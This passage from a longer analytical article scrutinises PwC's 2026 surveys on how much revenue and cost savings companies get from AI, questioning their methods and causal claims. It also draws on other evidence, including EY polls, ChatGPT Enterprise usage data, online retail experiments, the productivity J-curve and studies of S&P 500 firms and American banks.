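Some of the 38% probably comes from selling AI. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its product and raises the price can report higher revenue from AI, and so can a telecoms company that rents out computing power. These companies both sell and use AI, and PwC's figure does not separate the two. On its Dutch page about the technology sector, PwC (2026) describes such companies as already well advanced in using AI in their products, services and customer experience. A supermarket would find it harder to raise revenue this way, since few shoppers pay extra for AI.

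Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more valuable and sell them, typically after three to five years. AI could improve several of the companies a firm owns without changing the firm's revenue within 12 months, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how useful AI is in this industry. More of these CEOs reported an effect on costs, though 64% reported none.

PwC's industry and country figures are unweighted, so comparing 38% with the global 30% is only approximate. Asia Pacific accounted for 1,766 of the 4,454 CEOs, or 40%, according to PwC's *37% of Asia Pacific CEOs plan to expand beyond their traditional industry* (2026). If an industry's respondents include an unusually large share of Asian companies, its figure partly reflects conditions in Asia.

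### Countries

The results vary even more by country. In Britain, 21% of CEOs reported higher revenue from AI, according to PwC. The share was 17% in Ireland, according to Hayes's *Turning AI into real returns* (2026), and 15% in the Netherlands, where PwC Netherlands counted 93 respondents. PwC's *Business confidence among Hong Kong CEOs outpaces global average* (2026) puts the share in Hong Kong at 58%, about twice the global share.

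Chance cannot explain a range this wide. PwC surveyed 54 Hong Kong CEOs, according to its *29th Annual Global CEO Survey China Report*, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. Even the low end of Hong Kong's range, 45%, would be three times the Dutch figure.

India's 32% is less certain. It comes from PwC's *From potential to performance in the age of AI* (2026), which covers "nearly 50" Indian CEOs. According to a note under the chart, it includes only companies that applied AI to at least a moderate extent. This limit probably applies only to the Indian figures, because the global ones match those PwC gives elsewhere for all CEOs. The Indian percentages all fit a group of 37 CEOs, in which 32% would be 12 people. If the excluded CEOs had no gains, the share among all the Indian respondents would be about a quarter, slightly below the global figure. PwC may also have excluded some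 CEOs in Hong Kong, because no whole number of CEOs out of 54 rounds to 58%.

The share of CEOs reporting lower costs varied much less, from 23% in Ireland and 24% in the Netherlands to 27% in India, compared with 26% worldwide. This does not fit well with the explanation that companies gain more by using AI more widely, because Irish companies used it far less than the global average. The table shows the share of CEOs who said their company applied AI to a large or very large extent in each area.

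| Area of the business | Ireland | World |
|---|---|---|
| Demand generation (such as marketing and sales) | 13% | 22% |
| Support services (such as finance and personnel) | 11% | 20% |
| Products, services and experiences | 9% | 19% |
| Direction setting (such as strategy and planning) | 4% | 15% |
| Demand fulfilment (such as production and supply chains) | 2% | 13% |

Hayes, a director at PwC Ireland, attributes the weak Irish results to a gap between experimenting with AI and getting value from it across the company. That explanation fits the revenue figures, but it fits the cost figures less well. Irish CEOs were almost as likely as others to report lower costs, even though wide use of AI in support services and production, where savings seem most likely, was also rare in Ireland. National samples are small, so this is only a hint that revenue gains and cost savings may have different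 causes.

Edwin van Bommel, the AI specialist at PwC Netherlands, says European caution about AI is "undoubtedly" linked to stricter regulation. EU rules can be only part of the reason, since Switzerland is outside the EU and a similarly low share of its CEOs, 16%, reported higher revenue.

### PwC's explanation

PwC argues that isolated AI projects often produce no measurable value, and that returns come from using AI across the whole company in line with its strategy. For the first point, it cites "mounting evidence", a phrase that links to a much-quoted 2025 MIT report in the advance copy PwC (2026) prepared for the launch. PwC says wide use requires AI foundations, such as technology that a company can integrate AI into, a clear road map, formal risk management processes, and a culture that helps people adopt the tools.

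This explanation is plausible. Suppose an insurer builds software that reads invoices for its finance department. If the company's data and systems are compatible, it can reuse most of that software to check contracts and process claims, and each new use costs less than the one before. If every department keeps its records in a different system, each has to build its own software, and the company ends up with a collection of separate pilot projects. Road maps and risk processes also help by settling in advance which projects come first and who may approve them.

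PwC's main evidence for wide use comes from the vanguard, the 12% of companies that reported both higher revenue and lower costs from AI. Of these, 44% had applied AI to their products, services and experiences, compared with 17% of the others. PwC reports in its press release that vanguard companies were also two to three times as likely to have embedded AI extensively in areas such as demand generation and strategic decision-making.

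A company deciding what to do needs the opposite comparison, which is how often wide use leads to both gains. The published figures allow an estimate. Out of 1,000 companies, 120 would be in the vanguard, and 44% of those, or 53, would use AI widely in their products. Of the other 880, 17%, or 150, would do so too. That makes 203 wide users, of which 53, or 26%, had both gains. Among the 797 remaining companies, 67 had both gains, or 8%. Wide users therefore did about three times as well, but roughly three-quarters of them still did not get both gains. (The estimate is approximate because PwC adjusted the 44% and the 17% for differences between the two groups.)

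The evidence for foundations comes from CEOs' responses to seven statements about AI. CEOs most often agreed that their company's culture enables the adoption of AI (69%) and that its technology environment enables integration (67%). About half said they had a defined road map, and as many said they had responsible AI and risk processes. Fewer said they could attract good AI specialists (42%), invested enough in AI to meet the company's goals (40%), or had given their most-used AI tool access to all documents and data (29%).

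PwC then split the companies that used AI into those with foundations in at least six areas, apparently meaning agreement with six of the seven statements, and the rest. PwC gives these results for the whole world:

| | At least six foundations | Fewer than six |
|---|---|---|
| Higher revenue from AI | 53% | 23% |
| Lower costs from AI | 37% | 22% |

In the press release, PwC makes a stronger claim, that companies with strong foundations were three times as likely to report "meaningful financial returns". PwC does not define "meaningful". It may mean both higher revenue and lower costs, since the table gives ratios of only 2.3 for revenue and 1.7 for costs.

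These differences are large, but strong foundations were neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Nearly half of the companies with strong foundations reported no increase in revenue. Because fewer than a quarter of companies had strong foundations, most of the CEOs who reported higher revenue (about 60%) ran companies with fewer than six foundations.

One of the seven statements, that the company invests enough in AI "to meet company goals," is also a poor measure of preparation, because the answer depends on whether the company is meeting those goals. A CEO who is pleased with the results of AI will tend to agree, and one who has seen none may well conclude that the company should have spent more.

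### The profit margin finding

PwC says companies that applied AI widely to products, services and customer experiences had profit margins nearly four percentage points higher than those that did not. Profit margin is profit as a share of revenue, so four points would be $4 million a year for a company with $100 million in annual revenue. The press release attributes the finding to "separate PwC analysis" and gives no further details, such as each group's margin or the uncertainty around the gap.

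The gap looks too large for AI to have caused all of it. Companies in the CFO Survey planned to spend an average of about a quarter of 1% of revenue on AI. At that level, AI would have to bring in about $17 for every dollar spent to raise the margin by four points after covering its own cost. Wide users presumably spend more than the average company, but even at 1% of revenue, they would need $5 back for each dollar, every year. A few companies may achieve that, but it is hard to believe as an average for all wide users. Part of the gap probably existed before they adopted AI.

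### How PwC estimates cause and effect

Besides comparing averages, PwC used what it describes as "Bayesian multilevel regression analyses within a causal inference framework". Regression fits an equation that predicts an outcome, such as a company's profit margin, from several facts about the company.

An invented example shows why this is necessary. Suppose software companies that use AI widely have profit margins of 22%, and those that don't have margins of 20%. For retailers, the figures are 6% and 4%. In both industries, wide users have margins two points higher. But if 80% of the wide users are software companies and 80% of the others are retailers, the average margin is 18.8% for wide users and 7.2% for the rest. Most of that 11.6-point gap comes from the difference between software companies and retailers. Regression compares companies within the same industry and recovers the two-point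 difference.

"Multilevel" means that the equation accounts for groups such as countries and industries. If a group has few companies, the method pulls its estimate towards the average of all groups, so that a few unusual answers don't have too much influence. "Bayesian" means that the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and narrows it using the data. The result is a range of probable values, but PwC published only single numbers.

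In the last step, PwC uses the equation to estimate what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. In effect, it predicts each company's margin twice, once as if the company used AI widely and once as if it did not, and averages the difference. PwC calls this a counterfactual marginal effect.

PwC assumed that answers on a scale, such as how widely a company uses AI, have effects that always run in the same direction. Its equation can show that moving from limited to moderate use helps less than moving from moderate to wide use, but not that moderate use lowers profit and wide use raises it. That pattern might occur if companies had to pay for a difficult transition first.

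The larger limitation, which PwC itself states, is that the result is a causal effect only if its model of causes is correct, meaning that nothing outside the equation affects both AI use and the outcome. The equation also cannot show whether AI use or profit came first. PwC assumes in advance that AI use is the cause and profit is the effect.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Financial gains could also be a cause of wide AI use instead of a result. A company with high profits can afford to spread AI through its products, while a struggling one may have to cancel its pilots. A successful first project may also lead a company to use AI more widely. For example, a hotel chain might test AI pricing in ten hotels, see revenue rise and then extend it to the other 500. PwC asked about gains over the previous 12 months and the current state of AI in the company in the same survey, so its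 data would look much the same in either case.

Good management could also produce both the groundwork for AI and the reported gains. A well-run company is likely to have tidy data, a road map and a capable technology department, and also to grow and control its costs, whether or not AI contributes much. PwC adjusts for a company's size and location, but not for the quality of its management. PwC's chairman, Mohamed Kande, came close to naming this factor in a January interview with Fortune (2026), when he argued that success with AI depends on execution, which comes down to good management and leadership.

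Other findings in the same report strengthen this suspicion. PwC found higher profit margins among companies that planned large acquisitions and other big investments, earned more of their revenue in new sectors, or had many practices that support innovation. PwC presents each finding as a reason for other companies to do the same. Each of these activities may raise profits, but it is at least as likely that successful companies do more of everything, and that any ambitious activity PwC asked about would have correlated with higher margins.

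How strong would the effect of management have to be? Suppose 75% of companies with strong AI foundations are well managed, but only 15% of the others are. Suppose also that 65% of well-managed companies report higher revenue from AI, compared with 15% of badly managed ones, and that foundations have no effect at all. The share reporting higher revenue would then be:

With strong foundations: 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 15% = 52.5%

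Without them: 0.15 × 65% + 0.85 × 15% = 22.5%

These are almost exactly PwC's figures of 53% and 23%. But the example assumes that good management is five times as common in one group as in the other, and that it makes a very large difference to results. Management could easily explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, management would have to matter more than seems likely.

The remaining problem is that each CEO reported both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. An enthusiastic CEO may say that the company has a good culture for AI, sufficient investment and a sound road map, and may also credit AI with last year's sales. The two sets of answers would then agree even if neither was accurate. Adjusting for industry or company size does not fix this, because enthusiastic and sceptical CEOs can run otherwise identical companies.

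The August follow-up gives another reason to doubt PwC's explanation. About half of the CEOs reported a different impact from AI after only eight months, and a company's culture and computer systems seldom change that quickly. If foundations largely determined who gained, the vanguard should be fairly stable, unless the CEOs' answers are unreliable. PwC could clear up much of this by publishing how many of the original vanguard still reported both gains. It could also test whether foundations reported in autumn 2025 predicted new gains in summer 2026, which would at least measure the supposed cause before the effect.

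### What PwC can say in reply

PwC's best defence is that it adjusted for several of the most obvious rival explanations. Most of these analyses account for the company's industry, market concentration, size and location, and for how long the CEO had been in the job. So the finding isn't fully explained by software companies doing better than retailers, or by large companies being able to afford more than small ones. Adjusting for location also helps if CEOs in some countries give more optimistic answers than CEOs in others. PwC also states the assumption its causal interpretation depends on, which many publishers of business surveys don't do.

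The CEOs' answers also seem to reflect more than enthusiasm for AI. Companies with strong foundations differed from the others much more on revenue than on costs, whereas a CEO who simply admired AI might be expected to credit it with improving both.

Arithmetic also supports PwC's explanation. A pilot in one department will rarely pass the 2% cut-off, so a company almost has to use AI widely to appear in the vanguard. But this also means that the link between wide use and reported gains is partly a product of PwC's cut-off. A tool that loses money would also have a larger effect on the accounts if a company used it everywhere. To show that wide use pays, PwC would need to report how many wide users had higher costs without higher revenue, which it has not done.

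On balance, the CEO Survey supports a modest version of PwC's advice. A company that confines AI to a few pilots should not expect a visible difference in its total revenue or costs. The survey gives much weaker support to the promise that a company will join the vanguard if it builds the foundations and then extends its use of AI.

### The AI Performance Study

PwC returned to the question in its AI Performance Study, announced on 13 April 2026. According to the press release, *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026), 20% of companies captured 74% of the economic value from AI. The full study, *Want ROI from AI?*, adds that the most "AI-fit" companies performed 7.2 times as well as the others.

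The study covers a different group of companies from the CEO Survey, although PwC did the fieldwork the same autumn, in October and November 2025. PwC questioned 1,217 executives at the level of director or above. Of their companies, 91% were listed on a stock exchange, and 76% had revenue of at least $1 billion. In the CEO Survey, 60% of the organisations were privately owned and 28% had revenue that high.

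PwC measured the value companies got from AI by asking the executives what revenue and efficiency gains it had brought. It averaged each company's efficiency gains and cost reductions, combined that average with the revenue gain, and compared the total with the industry median. A positive score means that a company reported more from AI than a typical company in its industry.

The exact meaning of the score is unclear. PwC describes it in one place as the gains derived from AI and in another as the "proportion" of gains attributable to AI. A company that grew by 1% and credited all of that growth to AI would have a small gain from AI but a proportion of 100%.

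PwC scored AI fitness by asking the same executives about 60 practices, which it grouped into nine factors. The index is the sum of those factors. Six are foundations: strategy, investment, data and technology, workforce, governance and risk, and innovation. The other three concern use: how widely and deeply a company uses AI, how sophisticated its most advanced application is, and how far it uses AI to profit from "industry convergence". PwC uses that term to mean competing or cooperating across the old boundaries between industries. Its example is carmakers and healthcare providers working together on sensors that monitor a driver's health.

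PwC ranked the companies by fitness, divided them into fifths and calculated the average performance score of each fifth. The right-hand column of the table shows what the scores would be if the typical company in every industry gained 5 points (an invented figure) from AI.

| Fifth of companies, by AI fitness | PwC's score, relative to the median | Gain if the median is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Least fit | −2.6 | 2.4 |
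| Second | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Third | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Most fit | 15.7 | 20.7 |

The 7.2 is the top score, 15.7, divided by 2.2, the average of the other four. But zero on PwC's scale is the industry median, so the ratio compares distances from the median, not gains from AI. In the right-hand column, the fittest companies gained 2.9 times as much as the others, although the differences between the groups are the same. Dividing the top score by the bottom one on PwC's scale would give minus 6, which is meaningless. The gap of about 13.5 points between the fittest companies and the rest does reflect what executives reported, but the "7.2 times" figure depends on where PwC put the zero.

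The 74% refers to a different 20% of companies. PwC uses "AI leaders" for the companies with the best reported results, regardless of their fitness. Any group chosen for its large gains will have a large share of the total. In the CEO Survey, only 44% of companies reported any gain. Even if they had all gained equally, a subset of them making up 20% of all companies would have accounted for about 45% of the value. Value was more concentrated than that in the AI Performance Study, but 74% is less remarkable than it seems when compared with 20%.

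PwC found that leaders were 2.4 times as likely as other companies to have a catalogue of reusable AI components, about twice as likely to redesign workflows around AI, and 1.7 times as likely to have a documented framework for responsible AI. They were also 2.8 times as likely to report that AI had increased the number of decisions made without human intervention. Because PwC grouped companies by their reported results, these figures do not show how often other companies adopted the same practices and gained nothing.

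### Whether the study answers the objections

The study has the same main weaknesses as the CEO Survey. One executive at each company reported both its practices and its gains. The finding that employees at leading companies were twice as likely to trust AI's output is also based on executives' opinions of their employees. PwC asked about 12 further benefits, from faster product launches to better compliance and lower energy use or waste, and the leading companies scored higher on all of them. AI may have improved all of these things at those companies, or executives who are pleased with AI may rate it highly on whatever they are asked.

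Differences between regions raise a similar doubt, because executives in some regions may judge their own companies more strictly than executives in others. African companies averaged 5.7 on PwC's ten-point fitness scale, European companies 5.5 and North American companies 5.1, according to iAfrica. The sample may also explain the ranking, since only 85 of the companies were African and large listed companies may not be typical of the continent.

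The study also does not establish what came first. PwC writes that when companies with strong foundations increase their use of AI, their performance improves almost twice as much as it does at other companies. But PwC questioned the companies only once, so it did not observe any of them increasing their use. It compared companies that used AI more with companies that used it less, and described the difference as if it were a change over time. PwC uses the same comparison to promise that an underperforming company should see double the payoff from each new AI project once it adopts the right practices.

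Good management may still be a common cause, and the fitness index may even measure it directly. Several of the index's questions are about clear goals, accountable managers and the ability to move money to the best projects, which would help a company with or without AI. PwC adjusted the performance scores for industry but does not mention adjusting for company size or region in its description of the study, so the study is weaker than the CEO Survey on this point.

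PwC calls profiting from industry convergence the strongest influence on performance, but this factor is close to being a result itself. Executives who say they use AI to a large extent to "create new value through data" are already reporting a benefit from AI, so it would be surprising if they did not also report higher gains. The national results from the CEO Survey also fit this explanation badly. In Hong Kong, 58% of CEOs reported higher revenue from AI, but according to PwC only 6% of companies had entered new sectors (42% worldwide) and new products brought in 9% of revenue (20% worldwide). In Ireland, 47% had entered new sectors, but only 17% reported higher revenue from AI. Results from two countries cannot disprove a pattern among companies, but they are a reason not to assume that growing across industries generally raises the returns from AI.

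Despite its title, the study also does not measure return on investment. Its performance score counts gains without subtracting what companies spent to get them. Leaders invested 2.5 times the share of revenue in AI that other companies did, and in software, banking, and media and entertainment they spent about 5% of revenue. Some leaders may therefore have had larger gains but a lower return than a company that spent little.

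Similarly, none of the study's seven case studies shows what happened to the company's total revenue, costs or profit. PwC worked on six of them, and most describe faster or better work. At Wyndham, a hotel franchise company, AI cut the time needed to review changes to brand standards by 94%. At Southwest Airlines, it cut the time needed to plan the replacement of an old system for crew attendance and leave from ten weeks to five.

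Since most of the companies were listed, PwC could have compared the executives' answers with published accounts. That would better test whether deep adoption brings financial returns. PwC does use revenue per employee in its AI Jobs Barometer, and reports that labour productivity rose by 34% between 2018 and 2025 at companies in the industries most exposed to AI, and by 24% at those in the least exposed. This avoids relying on executives' opinions of AI, but exposure describes the kind of work an industry does, so a software company that has never bought an AI tool would still count as highly exposed.

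## How AI spending becomes revenue or savings, and where it is lost

An AI tool first changes how long a task takes or how well someone does it. For that to raise revenue or cut costs, staff have to use the tool and do something useful with the time they save. Then either customers have to buy the extra output or the company has to pay for fewer hours. The gain can be lost at any of these steps, so a CEO may have no financial return to report to PwC even if the tool works well.

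### A worked example

Take a company with revenue of $100 million, costs of $90 million and 500 employees, whose pay comes to $40 million. It buys an AI assistant that saves 20% of the time on tasks such as drafting letters and summarising documents, which make up 10% of payroll. The time saved is worth:

20% × 10% × $40 million = $800,000 a year

That is 2% of payroll but only 0.9% of total costs. Even if the assistant were free and the company cut payroll by the full value of the time saved, the CEO would have to report unchanged costs to PwC. To pass PwC's 2% cut-off, which is $1.8 million here, the assistant would have to save more than 45% of the time on those tasks.

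Suppose licences for the assistant cost $30 per employee per month, or $180,000 a year. Connecting it to the company's systems costs $200,000 once, and a day of training for everyone takes up $160,000 of paid time. The table compares a company that gets full use out of the assistant with one where staff save only 60% of the possible time and half of the saved time leads to nothing useful.

| | Full use | Partial use |
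|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $800,000 | $480,000 |
| Value the company keeps | $800,000 | $240,000 |
| First-year cost | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| First-year result | +$260,000 | −$300,000 |
| Result in each later year | +$620,000 | +$60,000 |

The two companies bought the same assistant, but the first earns a 48% return in the first year, while the second loses more than half of what it spent and needs another five years to recover the loss.

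The company could instead keep all its staff and use the saved time to try to sell more. If 2% more working time led to 2% more sales, revenue would rise by $2 million, right at PwC's cut-off. But if the company had to spend $1 million more on materials and other supplies, profit would rise by only $1 million before paying for the assistant, not much more than the $800,000 from cutting hours. The same time saving can therefore look much larger as revenue than as lower costs.

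### What companies can see of the cost

AI licences are easier to budget for than AI that is billed by use. Shrini, finance chief at the AI company Wyrework, explains in *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver* (2026) that vendors usually charge a fixed monthly price per user for chat assistants. For AI that works inside a business process, such as an agent answering customers' emails, they usually charge by the amount of text or the number of tasks. A pilot with a few hundred documents therefore gives little idea of what a company would pay to process all its documents.

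EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of PwC's rival EY, surveyed 1,200 CEOs in August and September 2026. Only 16% said they could see their AI costs in detail and in real time and had high confidence in the return, the Australian adviser Mark Neely reports in *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook* (2026). Another 56% could reliably see most of the costs and had reasonable confidence in the return. Because each answer combines knowledge of the cost with confidence in the return, a CEO who knew the cost exactly but thought the return was poor would fit neither.

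Among the 100 British CEOs in EY's survey, 14% could see the full cost of AI in real time, according to Shrini, and 32% reported significant gaps in their ability to judge the return. EY advises companies to count integration, cybersecurity, governance, process changes and training as well as the tools. EY sells help with most of these, but the advice is sound. In the worked example, licences make up only a third of the first-year cost.

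A company that notices an overrun may not be able to stop it quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs passed approved limits. This delay matters more as usage bills rise. In a July report by EY (2026), most of the senior American leaders polled were already reconsidering their approach because of rising bills.

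### Who uses the tools

Surveys usually rely on executives to say how much their companies use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations for their staff, to count the tokens, or pieces of words, that the system produced. The total grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025, so these earlier customers accounted for about half of the increase.

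This growth suggests that PwC asked its question early, since many companies that had bought AI by the autumn of 2025 would be using far more of it six months later. Tokens are an imperfect measure, though, because a longer answer uses more of them but is not necessarily more useful.

Use was uneven both between and within companies. The American listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than the others, and spent more heavily on research and on overheads such as sales and administration. Chatterji and colleagues compared workers at 1,764 organisations six months after adoption, using data on 17.4 million messages. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. So the CEOs who judge AI's effect in surveys are probably not the people who use it most.

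Staff most often used ChatGPT for writing, communication and pulling information together, but they also used it for planning, data analysis, legal work and finance. Such scattered use tends to produce many small savings, which are harder to turn into money than one large saving in a single department.

OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study, which measures use of one product, not the returns from it. Some of the companies it counts as non-adopters may use a competitor's AI. The six-month comparison includes only organisations whose accounts were still active at that point, so it leaves out any that had stopped using the product.

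Training can increase use, but it is expensive. EY (2025) found that employees who received more than 81 hours of AI training a year, about 4% of their working time, reported an average productivity gain of 14 hours a week, compared with a median of eight. They were also 55% more likely to leave, and if they do, another employer gets the benefit. These employees may already have been unusually ambitious or keen on AI, so the training may not explain their gains or departures.

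The eight hours are hard to reconcile with company results. They amount to a fifth of a 40-hour week, and a fifth of payroll in the worked example is $8 million. If the typical employee freed that much time and companies put it to use, nearly all CEOs would notice the effect. Either most of the time is wasted or employees overestimate what they save. Executives may overestimate too, since the finance chiefs in the CFO Survey perceived larger gains than their revenue figures implied.

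### Where the freed time goes

In the worked example, the assistant saves as much time as ten full-time employees work in a year. Spread across 500 people, that is 48 minutes a week each, or 2% of each person's working time, which is too little to make any one job unnecessary. The company could leave ten jobs vacant as people resign and divide their work among the remaining staff, but that takes time and a willing manager. Many CEOs may not want to do this. Andrea Guerzoni of EY-Parthenon said that chief executives did not yet regard AI as a replacement for workers, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*. A company that keeps its payroll unchanged can cut costs with AI only by spending less on other things, such as outside agencies and contractors.

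Companies can instead do more or better work with the same staff. Neely reports that 48% of CEOs in EY-Parthenon's autumn survey said they reinvested productivity gains in growth, innovation or transformation. Another 23% said that complexity, regulation, risk or new work absorbed the gains. An employee who saves an hour on a report may spend it checking the AI's output, attending a meeting about AI policy or answering longer emails that colleagues wrote with AI.

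Freed time can also count as "reinvested" without raising revenue, as when a team uses it to develop a product that nobody buys. In a separate poll of executives responsible for growth, EY (2026) found that 63% of companies used AI mainly for efficiency and productivity rather than to seek new revenue. A company that uses AI to save time but keeps its staff and has no plan to sell more will report little gain in answer to either of PwC's questions.

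A plan to sell more can still fail because of a bottleneck elsewhere. An engineering firm might use AI to write bids for contracts in half the time. It could then send out twice as many bids, but it would need engineers to carry out any extra work it won. If its rivals also used AI, customers would receive more bids for the same number of projects. The firm might then have to keep using AI just to hold its market share, with no increase in revenue.

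### Seven experiments in online retail

In online retail, AI can affect sales without first freeing anyone's time. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven uses of generative AI at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform randomly assigned shoppers, or in one case products, to either a version with generative AI or the existing version. It kept prices and everything else the same, so any difference in sales between the groups was due to either the AI or chance.

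| Use of generative AI | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions before a purchase | Sales up as much as 16.3% |
| Better interpretation of search queries | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Advertising and promotion | As low as no detectable effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Success rate up 15% |
| Translation of live chats | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

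Sales rose mainly because more shoppers bought something. The average value of a purchase barely changed, and customers did not return more products or give lower ratings. New and infrequent customers responded most, which makes sense if AI mainly helped people who were unfamiliar with the site.

The effects depended on what the AI replaced. The chatbot had the largest effect, but shoppers in its comparison group had no live help before buying. A shop whose staff already answer questions should expect a smaller gain. For search, the alternative to AI was software that already worked fairly well, and in most of the other cases it was people's work. A company will misjudge the gain if it evaluates only the AI tool and not its current method.

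The experiments also help explain why CEOs find AI's effect hard to see. The four uses that raised sales added an estimated $4.60 to $5.20 per consumer a year. Fang and colleagues put this at 5.5% to 6.2% of the growth in revenue per user in global e-commerce between 2023 and 2024, which implies growth of about $84 per user. An executive at a typical online retailer who looked only at total sales would have to pick out about $5 from that $84 increase. The platform could measure the effect because it had a comparison group, which few of the CEOs who answered PwC's survey probably had for their whole company.

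Even this study follows the effect of AI only as far as sales, and it does not subtract the cost of building and running the AI. The platform connects shoppers with independent sellers, so it presumably keeps only part of what shoppers spend. At a commission of 10%, the $5 would bring it 50 cents. Managers had picked the uses they considered most promising, so an average AI project would probably do worse. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third was its employee.

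The gains might also shrink as competitors catch up. If every online shop adds a good chatbot, a shop that used one to win sales from the others will lose some of those sales again. But several AI tools may work better together than separately. The platform evidently expected to benefit, because it went from a handful of AI uses in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025.

### The productivity J-curve

Most companies cannot raise sales within weeks by adding AI to a website, because they have to reorganise work first. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why this could make the early results look bad. They argue that a technology with uses across the whole economy, such as computers or AI, pays off only with other investments, including new processes, skills and ways of organising data. Economic statistics measure much of this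 investment poorly because what it produces is hard to count or sell.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce goods worth $20 million a year. Five of them spend a year reorganising the company's work around AI instead of making goods. Recorded output falls to $19 million with the same number of employees, so measured labour productivity falls by 5%. But if the reorganisation is worth the $1 million of goods they would have made, the company has still produced $20 million of value, and $1 million of it isn't counted in the statistics.

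Some years later, the reorganised company produces $22 million of goods with the same 100 people, so measured productivity is 10% above its starting point. This time the statistics overstate the company's productivity, because they include the extra goods but leave out the earlier investment that helped produce them. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it began, roughly in the shape of a J.

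Company profits can follow a similar path for a different reason, which is how accountants treat the spending. A company that buys a $1 million machine can usually spread the cost over the machine's expected life, for example $200,000 a year for five years. If it spends $1 million on training and reorganisation, it generally has to subtract the whole amount from profit straight away, even if the benefits last as long.

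Consultants often use the theory to explain disappointing results from AI. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* describes a "delayed payoff" in Britain, where the costs of exploring and introducing AI still exceed the benefits for many firms. But the theory explains a later rise only if the hidden investment was worth making. If the five employees spent the year on a reorganisation that achieved nothing, the first year's figures would be the same.

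### Profits at large American companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for a J-curve in the accounts of 510 companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. They extracted the passages about AI from the companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2025 and used the language model GPT-5-mini to score them from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). The law forbids misleading statements in these reports, which should discourage exaggeration, and the scores agreed fairly well with other data on which industries use AI most. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5.

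They then compared each company's net profit margin at different scores with its own margin in years when it scored 1, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| AI score | All companies | Outside technology | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring) | −1.1 | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| 3 (pilot) | −1.7 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| 4 (used in production) | +2.8 | +2.4 | +4.3 |
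| 5 (deeply integrated) | +5.7 | +12.6 | +5.0 |

Yu and colleagues report profit margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower among early adopters and about 6 points higher among deep adopters. A 6-point increase would raise a company from the sample's average margin of 12% to about 18%.

The evidence for the dip in the J-curve is weaker than the evidence for the later rise. Across all companies, chance could explain both early falls. Technology companies show no dip. At other companies, the 2.7-point fall at the pilot stage is statistically significant, but it shrinks to 1.7 points and is no longer significant when Yu and colleagues also allow for changes within each sector.

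The rise is more statistically robust, but its size is suspicious. A gain of 12.6 points would double the average company's margin, and it comes from only 19 non-technology companies that reached the top score, so a few unusual companies could have a large influence on the result. When Yu and colleagues compared stock-market value with the book value of assets, deep adopters outside technology appeared to be worth 23% less than they would have been without AI. Leaving out two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, cut the gap to about 13%.

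The scoring may create part of the link with profit. To score 5, a company must describe AI as a core part of its strategy "and financial performance". A company that has tried AI throughout its business but made no money from it is less likely to describe AI that way, so it may score lower and not count as a deep adopter.

Some high scores may also reflect sales of AI or of equipment for it. Amphenol, which makes electronic connectors, went from a score of 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, a period of heavy spending on data centres. Its margin may reflect demand for connectors more than the company's use of AI. The same problem affects the chipmakers and cloud companies among the deep adopters, which supply AI as well as use it.

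Yu and colleagues also examined revenue per employee, a common measure of labour productivity, and report no significant association with AI adoption. But in their detailed results, revenue per employee across all companies was about 4% to 5% lower at the exploring and pilot stages than at a score of 1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among deep adopters it was still about 3% lower, though that gap could be due to chance. This looks like the initial dip of a J-curve without the later rise, although the companies may have turned to AI because their revenue per employee was already falling.

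The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If AI had helped deep adopters sell the same amount with fewer staff, revenue per employee should have risen along with profit. The higher margins must come from somewhere else, such as lower spending on suppliers, or taxes and one-off gains that have little to do with AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that companies may be slow to adjust their workforce, that bottlenecks elsewhere may limit output, or that staff may not use the tools their IT department has developed. Any of these could plausibly explain flat productivity, but none explains the higher profits. The researchers describe their results as correlations and do not claim that AI caused them.

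### Returns at American banks

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, does claim to measure cause and effect. Kikuchi finds that adopting generative AI lowered American banks' return on equity (annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. The average return in the data was 10.8%, so a typical bank would have lost about 40% of its profit.

Kikuchi used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares banks that adopted AI with a weighted average of banks that did not. The weights are chosen so that the two groups' returns moved alike before 2023, and any later gap between them is the estimated effect of AI. This improves on a simple average of non-adopters because returns at a large national bank and a small local lender might have moved differently even without AI.

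The estimate rests on only ten adopting banks and 36 comparison banks, although the full dataset covers 809. A bank counted as an adopter once its 2023 regulatory filings mentioned a term such as "generative AI" or "ChatGPT". A bank that warned investors about fraudsters using ChatGPT could therefore count as an adopter, while one that used AI without mentioning it would not.

Another problem is that Kikuchi starts the AI period in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and rising interest rates were straining many American lenders. The method removes shocks that hit all banks equally, but not those that hit the ten adopters harder than the comparison banks.

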